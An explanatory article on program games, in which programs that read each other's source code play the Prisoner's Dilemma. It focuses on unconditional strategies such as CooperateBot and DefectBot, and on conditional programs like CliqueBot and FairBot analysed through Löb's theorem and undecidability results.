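# Unconditional strategies in program games: programs that always cooperate or always defect

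## The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move directly. The program receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses a move on its player's behalf. It can use that code to treat opponents differently, cooperating with one and refusing to cooperate with another, but it doesn't have to. A constant program, or unconditional strategy, ignores the code it receives and returns the same action against every opponent. The two standard examples are the program that always cooperates and the program that always defects. Their moves are easy to predict, but how well they will do is harder to predict because it depends on how the programs that read them respond. This question is usually studied in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

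### The base game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story that goes with it. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

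Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the outcomes the following values, where more is better and Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates (C) | Column defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates (C)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects (D)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoff numbers vary between papers, but the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as a player gets the most from defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, still less from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating with a defector.

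A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns Row 1 more in both cases, so it is the best response to either action. It therefore strictly dominates cooperation, which means it does better whatever the opponent does. The same holds when Row is uncertain about Column. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 from defecting, which is 1 more for any q.

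A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting, so those outcomes are not equilibria either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Both players would be better off cooperating, since each would get 2 instead of 1.

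Howard points out that when the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, every Nash equilibrium still has both players defecting throughout, but that cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome when the number of rounds is uncertain. A player can then punish a defection in a later round. A single round leaves no chance to punish, and neither player's action can depend on the other's, because neither sees the other's before choosing. Program games make that dependence possible without adding rounds.

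### The program game

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, a study of programs written by large language models (LLMs), describe a sequence of play that comes, for a single game, to this:

1. Each player submits a program.
2. Each program receives the source code of the other program as its input.
3. Both programs run, halt, and return an action, C or D.
4. The players receive the payoffs that the base game assigns to that pair of actions.

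The notation p(q) means the action that program p returns when its input is the code of program q. If Player 1 submits p and Player 2 submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table above gives the payoffs for that pair. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) express this rule as a two-line Python function. They distinguish the base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the programs act, from the game between the programs' designers, in which the possible moves are all the programs the designers could write. The payoffs go to the designers.

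In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz assumes that the actions the programs select take effect in parallel, as in any one-shot game, so neither program sees the other's move before choosing its own. To react to that move, a program has to work it out from the other program's code.

Howard considers the obvious design, in which a program reads its opponent's code, simulates what the opponent will do on receiving the program's own code, and then picks the best reply. Two programs of this kind never finish when they play each other, because each has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on. The game therefore needs a rule about halting. Howard requires an answer within a specified time or number of program steps. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, so every program halts, and gives a very bad payoff to any player who submits a faulty program. *Formalization, Transparency,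 and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts the players to a set of programs any two of which halt on each other's code.

The dominance argument does not settle which program to submit. Howard also considers a version of it, in which a program returns D without simulating the opponent because D gives Row a payoff one higher than C whatever the opponent does. This is correct as a claim about actions, since it compares Row's two payoffs while holding Column's action fixed. But in the program game each player chooses a program, and the other player's program reads it before acting. Replacing one program with another can therefore change Column's action as well as Row's.

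### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz's central definition carries the Nash equilibrium over to this larger game. A pair of programs (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. If U₁(p, q) is the payoff to Player 1 when the players submit p and q, the condition for Player 1 is

U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ that Player 1 could submit,

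and the matching condition holds for Player 2. The opponent's program stays fixed in this test. The opponent's action need not, and it is this difference that makes room for cooperation.

The simplest program to exploit it bears the name CliqueBot, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies of itself:

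```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_own_code: return C
    else: return D
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each program finds its own text in its input, so both return C and each player earns 2. If Player 1 submits any other program instead, the code doesn't match and Player 2's CliqueBot returns D. Player 1 then earns 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than the 2 from submitting CliqueBot. The same is true for Player 2, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

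In the base game, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches from C to D raises their payoff from 2 to 3 if the opponent still cooperates. No program that Player 1 could write will earn that 3 against CliqueBot. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and those copies cooperate back, so it defects against any program that would defect against it. This makes CliqueBot unexploitable, the term Barasz and colleagues use for a program that never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

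A program can't contain a complete copy of itself to compare with its opponent, because the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Tennenholtz solves this by giving his programming language a term for the text of the program in which it appears. Howard shows that an ordinary language is enough. His program consists of instructions followed by the text of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's program begins with the quoted text and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. Any program that passes both checks must be identical, letter for letter, to the one doing the checking. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

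He also calculated how CliqueBot, which he called MIRROR, would score in an imaginary round-robin tournament between five copies of it and five programs that always defect, with each pair playing once. A defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, because every opponent defects against it, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot scores 2 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Its 4-point lead comes entirely from the games against its copies, since it and the defectors score equally when they play each other.

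One could object that two players with the same program are really one individual, and that an individual playing against itself faces no dilemma. Howard replies that a program could check only the subroutine its opponent uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if that matches its own. Two programs could then cooperate even if they differed in every other respect.

A more practical weakness is that trivial edits break the match. Howard observes that adding spaces to one line creates a new type that recognises its own copies but not the originals. The two versions would defect against each other and earn 1 apiece, although their programmers had the same idea. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria extremely fragile for this reason. Two players reach the equilibrium only if they have settled on the same text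 beforehand. Much of the later work has looked for programs that respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than its exact text, either by proving facts about the opponent's code or by running it.

### Where the setting came from

Howard credits the starting idea to K. G. Binmore, who suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a program as an integer, so a player who can see it can read the program. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. R. P. McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, worked out the self-recognising program and its use in the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished article of 1984. Howard arrived at both ideas independently and discovered McAfee's article only just before his own paper went to print in 1988.

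Howard wanted a clear version of an argument that Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically, so each can count on the other to do whatever it does itself, and both should cooperate. When the players are people, this argument quickly raises questions about free will and backwards causation. Howard's model relies on neither. It assumes that each program can read the other, but not that the players are rational.

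Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, along with a general theory that extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer, in which a program is both a list of instructions for a machine to carry out and a file that other programs can read and compare. CliqueBot relies on both roles. Critch and colleagues later gave the field a broader name, open-source game theory, because they want to study how such programs behave whether or not their designers are in equilibrium.

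### Two programs that ignore their input

Before bringing in his version of CliqueBot, Tennenholtz mentions the programs that someone would naively think of first, which just state an action. Barasz and colleagues call them CooperateBot and DefectBot, to keep the programs distinct from the actions they return:

```
CooperateBot(opponent_code):
    return C
```

```
DefectBot(opponent_code):
    return D
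```

Both receive the opponent's code, exactly as CliqueBot does, and neither does anything with it. Running the three programs against one another gives these payoffs, with Row's again first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the upper left are the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so if players could submit only constant programs, letting the programs read each other would make no difference. DefectBot loses its advantage in the third column, where it earns 1 against CliqueBot, while a second CliqueBot would earn 2. D is still the best reply to CliqueBot's defection, but CliqueBot defects because it has read DefectBot's code and found that it differs from its own.

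The table suggests what a player loses by submitting a program that ignores its input, but it cannot establish this, because CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own. That includes DefectBot, but also any program that chooses its move by carefully analysing its opponent, and even a copy of CliqueBot with one extra space. Separating the loss from ignoring the input from the loss from having a different text requires opponents that respond to a program's behaviour, and an exact definition of constant behaviour.

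## What makes a program constant

In the p(q) notation, where p is the program and q the opponent it reads, p is constant if there is a single action a such that

p(q) = a for every admissible program q,

where the admissible programs are those that the rules allow a player to submit. A program is conditional if its action differs between at least two of them. Every program that uses no randomness is one or the other.

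Duclaux and colleagues build constant programs into the rules of their game. They assume that for each action, a player may submit a program that ignores its input and plays that action, and they use the same letter for the program and the action. The program game therefore contains the base game as a small part.

The definition amounts to a counterfactual test of whether p's output would stay the same if the code of its opponent q were replaced with that of any other program q′ and nothing else were changed. Other things, such as p's payoff, may still change. For example, when a CooperateBot faces DefectBot instead of another CooperateBot, its payoff falls from 2 to 0, but it still plays C.

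If swapping one opponent for another changes a program's output, the program is conditional. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that the program is constant, because the tester may not have tried an opponent that would change it. For example, CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a tester who never showed it its own code would mistake it for DefectBot.

Very few of the possible behaviours are constant. With n admissible opponents and two actions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign an action to each opponent, and only two of them are constant. For ten opponents, that is 2 out of 1,024. The proportion is larger in the simpler model of *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), where a strategy responds to the other player's action rather than to code. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has four strategies, of which two are constant (always cooperate and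 always defect) and two are conditional (copy the other player and do the opposite).

In this model, a constant strategy also guarantees a definite outcome. If both players copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their strategies. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of actions fits. If one player's strategy is constant, its action is fixed, the other strategy gives a reply to that action, and only that pair fits. Bastianello and Ismail note that Nigel Howard's 1971 theory of "metagames" (he is not the Howard who wrote the BASIC program) let only one player at a time respond while the other played a fixed action. An opponent that simulates a constant program also avoids the endless regress, since a simulation of CooperateBot stops at once.

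### The program, its author and its readers

A constant program can't react to its opponent once the match has begun, but its designer may have thought hard about opponents before choosing it. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game that the programs play from the game that their designers play. Being constant restricts only how the program plays, not how its designer chooses it.

Suppose an author must choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot. The author believes the opponent will be either a program that cooperates only if it reads the exact text of CooperateBot, with probability r, or DefectBot, with probability 1 − r. CooperateBot earns 2 against the first and 0 against the second, for an expected payoff of 2r, while DefectBot earns 1 against either. CooperateBot is therefore the better choice if r is above one half, and DefectBot is better if r is below it, so the choice depends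 on what the author expects of the opponent. But if the author submits CooperateBot and the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, CooperateBot still cooperates and earns 0, because its action doesn't depend on the opponent's program.

The example also shows that a constant program can affect what its opponent does. Against the program that looks for CooperateBot's text, CooperateBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 1, entirely because of what that program reads. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a player can gain by committing irreversibly to a strategy, and Bastianello and Ismail cite this work as an early source of their own idea. Submitting a constant program is a very simple way to make such a commitment, and the opponent's program can check it by reading the code.

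### Constant behaviour in complicated code

The definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so how someone wrote a program doesn't settle whether it is constant. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, separate the text of a program from the strategy that the text defines, which they treat as a function from program texts to actions. Many different texts can define the same strategy. Here is a program that defines the same one as CooperateBot:

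```
BusyCooperator(opponent_code):
    n = number of characters in opponent_code
    if n is even: return C
    else: return C
```

A program that reads its input, computes something from it and branches on the result is still constant if every branch returns C. It could also simulate its opponent against a hundred other programs before branching and remain constant, as long as the simulations halted.

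A program can be constant even when its author meant it to react. Critch and colleagues define a family of programs called CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". CUPOD(k) searches every string of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will defect against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. In their example of CUPOD(10) against DefectBot, DefectBot will defect, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates. If a proof has to spell out its conclusion, CUPOD(10) cooperates with every other opponent too, because the statement that the opponent defects is already longer than ten characters.

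With a limit of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at about 200,000 pages, the search finds a proof that DefectBot will defect, so CUPOD defects. It still cooperates with CooperateBot, because no valid proof can show that CooperateBot will defect. Only the limit differs between the code of this conditional version and that of the constant one. The mirror-image program DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, behaves as a DefectBot when its limit is ten characters.

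A program's length doesn't show whether it is constant either. CliqueBot has two lines and is conditional, while CUPOD(10) checks an enormous number of strings but always takes the same action.

### Programs that toss a coin

In Tennenholtz's programming language, the instruction DO(x, y) means "cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y". CooperateBot is DO(1, 0) and DefectBot is DO(0, 1). A program that consists only of DO(0.5, 0.5) isn't constant, because it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, even against the same opponent. But the opponent's code doesn't affect those probabilities, so this input-blind random program is unconditional in the same sense as CooperateBot.

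To cover programs that randomize, the counterfactual test has to compare probabilities instead of single actions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses a setup that allows this, in which each program defines a function from the opponent's program to a possibly random choice between C and D. A program is input-blind if it plays C with the same probability x against every opponent. A random program can still be conditional, such as a version of CliqueBot that cooperates with probability 0.9 with its own copies and 0.1 with everyone else.

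If the opponent's action is fixed, mixing gives an expected payoff between those of the two constant programs. A program that cooperates with probability x expects 2x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − x against an opponent that cooperates, and 1 − x against one that defects. In both cases, raising x lowers the expected payoff by the same amount, just as in the base game.

Randomising before submission can give a different payoff from randomising during the match, because the opponent can read only the result of the earlier coin toss. Critch and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz lets the programs randomise while they run, whereas a related model by Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet has deterministic programs and lets the designers randomise when choosing among them. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with the exact text of CooperateBot. A designer who tosses a fair coin to choose between CooperateBot and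 DefectBot earns 2 half the time and 1 half the time, or 1.5 on average. A designer who submits DO(0.5, 0.5) also cooperates half the time, but earns only 0.5 on average because the program's text never matches CooperateBot's and the opponent always defects.

### Constant against some opponents and not others

Whether a program is constant depends on which opponents are allowed. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, CupodTrollBot, that cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, their name for CUPOD. CupodTrollBot is therefore conditional if CupodBot is among the allowed opponents. Otherwise it always cooperates, and its results are the same as a constant cooperator's.

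CliqueBot behaves like this too. If only one player in Howard's imaginary tournament had submitted it, it would have met no copies of itself, defected in every game and scored what a DefectBot would have scored in its place. A record of matches therefore shows at most that a program was constant against the opponents it met. In practice, one tournament entry acted as a DefectBot by accident.

### Constant programs as formulas

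Barasz and colleagues also express these programs as formulas of Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Each formula has one free variable, x, which stands for the opponent's Gödel number. Replacing x with a particular opponent's number gives a sentence that is true or false. The program cooperates if the sentence is true and defects if it is false.

The formula x = x is true for every number, so it describes CooperateBot. Its negation, x ≠ x, is false for every number and describes DefectBot. The formula "x is even" describes a conditional program, which cooperates with the opponents that happen to have even Gödel numbers. In general, CooperateBot is equivalent to "true" for every input and DefectBot to "false":

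CooperateBot(x) ↔ ⊤ and DefectBot(x) ↔ ⊥.

Barasz and colleagues call two programs X and Y behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent Z, Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with Z if and only if Y does. Any program that always halts and cooperates, such as BusyCooperator or CUPOD(10), is behaviourally equivalent to CooperateBot, because Peano Arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes.

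Behaviourally equivalent programs can be treated differently. CooperateBot earns 2 against the program that looks for its exact text, while BusyCooperator earns 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program behavioural if it takes the same action against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents. CliqueBot is not behavioural, since it cooperates with itself and defects against a copy with an extra space. They prove that a large class of programs is behavioural, which includes any program whose action depends only on what it can prove about how the opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. The exact text of a constant program doesn't affect its payoff against a behavioural opponent, so any loss comes from its behaviour.

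### No algorithm recognises every constant program

A program that begins by checking whether its opponent is constant cannot get the right answer for every opponent, even if the rules admit only programs that always halt. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining from a machine's description whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every machine.

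Take any machine M that runs without input, and use it to build the following program:

```
P_M(opponent_code):
    run M for as many steps as opponent_code has characters
    if M has halted: return D
    else: return C
```

P_M always halts, even if M doesn't, because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. If M halted almost immediately, P_M would defect against every opponent, and so would be constant even though M halts. To prevent this, we add enough idle steps to the start of M that it can't halt within a number of steps equal to the length of the shortest admissible program. These idle steps don't change whether M ever halts.

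If M never halts, it is still running at the end of the allotted steps, however long the opponent's code is, so P_M always returns C and is constant.

Now suppose M halts at step t. Then P_M is conditional, because it cooperates with the shortest admissible program, which has fewer than t characters, and defects against any opponent with t or more characters. Such opponents always exist, because anyone can lengthen CooperateBot by adding spaces.

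So P_M is constant exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program is constant would solve the halting problem, because we could construct P_M from any machine M and test whether P_M is constant. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no algorithm can tell for every program whether it is constant.

Suppose, for example, that M derives the consequences of Peano Arithmetic one after another and halts if it reaches a contradiction. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, as practically all mathematicians believe, M never halts, so P_M cooperates with everyone and is behaviourally equivalent to CooperateBot. For any particular opponent, Peano Arithmetic can prove that P_M cooperates by working through the steps. But a single proof that P_M cooperates with every opponent would also prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness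 theorem, a consistent Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

If a conditional program always halts, running it against one admissible opponent after another will eventually produce two different actions. If the program is constant, the search never ends and so gives no answer. The proof also assumes that there is no limit on the length of the opponents' code. When the set of admissible programs is finite, as in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, running a program against all of them settles the question, provided there is time to do so.

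The result is closely related to Rice's theorem, proved by H. G. Rice and published in 1953, by which no algorithm can decide from a program's text whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all computable functions have it or none do. Constancy isn't trivial, since CooperateBot has it and CliqueBot doesn't. But Rice's theorem is about languages in which some programs run forever, and program games usually exclude such programs.

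Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that some non-trivial properties become decidable when every program in a language halts. One such property uses a numbering of the programs and a limit h(n) that never falls and eventually passes every number. A function has the property if, for every n, some program numbered no higher than h(n) reproduces the function's first n outputs. If program number i computes the function, it reproduces all the outputs, so only the finitely many values of n where h(n) is below i need checking. In the languages Hoyrup considers, reading the program can therefore settle a question that no finite number of test runs could settle alone.

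Admitting only programs that always halt doesn't make constancy decidable, because P_M always halts. Admitting only fast programs wouldn't help either, since P_M runs M for no more steps than its input has characters. Van der Hoek and colleagues met a similar obstacle when they considered a program that would cooperate with any opponent whose behaviour matched its own. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so they replaced full programs with simple decision trees that an algorithm can analyse.

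### Why CooperateBot is still easy to recognise

These results rule out a method that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that Rice's theorem leaves open whether a machine can decide the matter for a particular function. To recognize CooperateBot, it is enough to compare the opponent's code with CooperateBot's. A slightly more general check is to look for any use of the input. If a program always halts, uses no randomness and never refers to its opponent's code, its action can't depend on that code. This check never classifies a conditional program as constant, but it misses BusyCooperator and CUPOD(10), which use their input.

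CooperateBot is also easy to prove things about. Duclaux and colleagues show that a single fixed-length proof establishes that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only the few symbols needed to write that number, so DUPOC finds a proof once its limit on proof length is large enough.

CupodTrollBot also cooperates with DUPOC, but only because it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and finds none. To prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, DUPOC would have to prove within k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof this short would settle an open problem about how long a proof of consistency has to be. It is therefore unknown whether DUPOC cooperates with CupodTrollBot, even though CupodTrollBot, like CooperateBot, cooperates with DUPOC.

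## How conditional programs react, and what they do against constant ones

A conditional program can compare its opponent's code with another text, run it, or search for a proof of what it will do. CooperateBot and DefectBot are the easiest opponents for all three methods, because their moves don't depend on the program they are playing against. An opponent that also reads its opponent's code is harder, and the simplest example is a copy of the program itself.

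### Comparing text

CliqueBot defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot because neither program's text matches its own. Defecting gives CliqueBot a higher payoff against CooperateBot, but it would also defect against any other program whose text differed, even one that rewarded cooperation.

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written several papers on these games, gave an example of a mismatch not caused by spacing. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Filan pointed out that the two programs don't behave identically, since each cooperates with a program that the other defects against.

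A program can also check the text for something other than a match with its own. Oesterheld mentioned one that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a", which the rules allow although nobody has a reason to submit it. Here is the same program with a different letter:

```
FifthLetterBot(opponent_code):
    if the fifth character of opponent_code is "e": return C
    else: return D
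```

FifthLetterBot chooses its move by the fifth character of its opponent's name. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which looks like a sensible response to their behaviour. But it also defects against BusyCooperator, which always cooperates, because the fifth character in its name is a "C", and against its own copies, because theirs is an "h".

A programmer could instead give CliqueBot a list of other texts to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmer would have to do all the reasoning about those programs beforehand. A program that runs its opponent or proves facts about it can deal with opponents its author never thought of.

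### Running the opponent

The obvious way to use simulation is to do whatever the opponent would do:

```
SimulatorBot(opponent_code):
    return the action of opponent_code on input my_own_code
```

Against CooperateBot, the simulation returns C, so SimulatorBot cooperates and both earn 2. Against DefectBot, it returns D, so SimulatorBot defects and both earn 1. One simulation is enough in each case. The method works equally well on BusyCooperator, whose text looks nothing like CooperateBot's.

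SimulatorBot never finishes against a copy of itself, because it falls into the regress that Howard described. It can't stop at the thousandth level, because the copy there has the same code and input as the one at the top and, without randomness, must do the same thing. The rules can impose an answer, for instance by treating a program that never halts as a defector, but under that rule two SimulatorBots defect against each other.

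Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by adding a coin toss. His program is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.05:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return the action of opponent_code on input my_own_code
```

Against CooperateBot, it cooperates whether or not it runs the simulation, and both players earn 2. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the D that the simulation returns. The expected payoffs are

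ε-grounded FairBot: ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 − ε

DefectBot: ε × 3 + (1 − ε) × 1 = 1 + 2ε.

With ε = 0.05, the ε-grounded FairBot earns 0.95 against DefectBot, which earns 1.10. The ε-grounded FairBot can therefore be exploited, since it sometimes cooperates with an opponent that defects. But DefectBot gains only 0.10 over mutual defection, while CooperateBot earns 2 against the same program.

An input-blind random program gets a result between these two. If it cooperates with probability x, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the random program expects

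2[ε + (1 − ε)x] + (1 − x) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

This rises with x as long as ε is below one half, but against an opponent with a fixed action, every increase in x lowers the payoff. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where mutual cooperation yields 3 and defecting against a cooperator yields 4.

Two ε-grounded FairBots always cooperate with each other. Each run returns C with probability ε and otherwise starts another run and copies its result. Eventually one run returns C without starting another, so all the earlier runs return C too. This happens at run n with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε, so the average number of runs is 1/ε. The number of runs has no upper limit, but when ε = 0.05, the average is 20 and the number exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time.

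Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the expected loss against DefectBot from 0.05 to 0.01, but raises the average number of runs in self-play from 20 to 100. Against a constant program, the number of simulations never exceeds one, however small ε is.

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A run that returns C without simulating corresponds to the first round, and a run that copies the simulation's result corresponds to a later round. Tit for tat loses to a constant defector only in the first round. Similarly, the ε-grounded FairBot loses to DefectBot only when the coin toss makes it cooperate without simulating.

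The action that ends the chain determines the result of self-play. If the program returned D with probability ε instead of C, two copies would always defect against each other, because every chain would end in a D that the earlier runs copy. The change would hardly matter against the constant programs. The program would always defect against DefectBot and would cooperate with CooperateBot with probability 1 − ε.

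With more than two players, the chain of simulations can turn into a tree. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that a run that simulates n opponents leads on average to n(1 − ε) further runs. With two opponents and ε = 0.05, that is 1.9, so the tenth level contains an expected 613 runs, and the total grows without limit. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this. If both opponents are constant, neither starts a simulation, so the problem doesn't arise.

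Cooper and colleagues note that the ε-grounded FairBot is easy to implement and works against programs that are hard to interpret. It needs only the opponent's action, which is also why it can't distinguish CooperateBot from a copy of itself. The simulation returns C in both cases.

### Searching for a proof

FairBot doesn't run its opponent. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it:

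```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves that opponent_code
       returns C on input my_own_code: return C
    else: return D
```

Strictly speaking, this isn't a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. DUPOC(k) is a version that a computer could run, at least in principle, because it considers only proofs of up to k characters:

```
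DUPOC(k)(opponent_code):
    for every string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a proof that opponent_code returns C
           on input my_own_code: return C
    return D
```

The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is immediate, because CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C and the proof doesn't have to refer to DUPOC's search. If k is large enough, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and both players earn 2. If k is too small, DUPOC defects and earns 3, so it does better in this match when it can't find the proof.

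Against DefectBot, DUPOC searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, which is false. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such proof exists at any length. DUPOC therefore defects whatever k is, and both players earn 1. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit FairBot or DUPOC, since they cooperate only after finding a proof that the opponent will cooperate too.

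### FairBot against itself

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, although each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. This is surprising because neither seems able to go first, which suggests that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including himself, all got the answer wrong at first. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% predicted defection.

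In fact the two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some statement, it can prove the statement itself. In symbols, where Prov(S) means that S has a proof in Peano Arithmetic:

if Peano Arithmetic proves Prov(S) → S, then it proves S.

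By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove Prov(S) → S only for statements S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano Arithmetic believes the implication for every S, even for a false statement such as 0 = 1, which presumably has no proof. But if Peano Arithmetic could prove the implication for 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof, FairBot's search succeeds and FairBot cooperates, so S is true. Peano Arithmetic proves this implication, Prov(S) → S, from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it also proves S, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

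The proof of Löb's theorem explains how this escapes the regress that traps SimulatorBot. For FairBot, it goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then S". A sentence can refer to itself in this way by much the same technique that lets a program contain its own text.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then Peano Arithmetic proves "if Ψ has a proof, then S". It can also check the proof of Ψ, and so proves "Ψ has a proof". Putting these together, it proves S.
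3. If S has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so S is true.
4. By steps 2 and 3, if Ψ has a proof, then S is true. But this is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ, and Peano Arithmetic can do so by the same argument.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, S follows from step 4.

Only step 3 depends on FairBot's code. A simulation has to run every level of "what will it do if I do this", while Ψ refers to itself in a single finite sentence.

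Barasz and colleagues repeat the argument for two FairBots with different source code and show that they still cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A is provable, the second cooperates, and if B is provable, the first cooperates. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, use different systems of axioms.

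*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that FairBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. If Peano Arithmetic proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, whether or not it simulates FairBot. Here too, a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. CliqueBot would defect against both programs, and both would defect against it, except that the ε-grounded FairBot would occasionally cooperate.

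DUPOC(k) can use only proofs that fit into k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself once k is large enough. As in the proof about CooperateBot, raising k lengthens the proof only by the extra digits needed to write k. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Critch had assumed that checking a proof inside the system takes a proof whose length is proportional to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues used a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument checks only proofs far shorter than k.

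### Why a failed search is harder to prove

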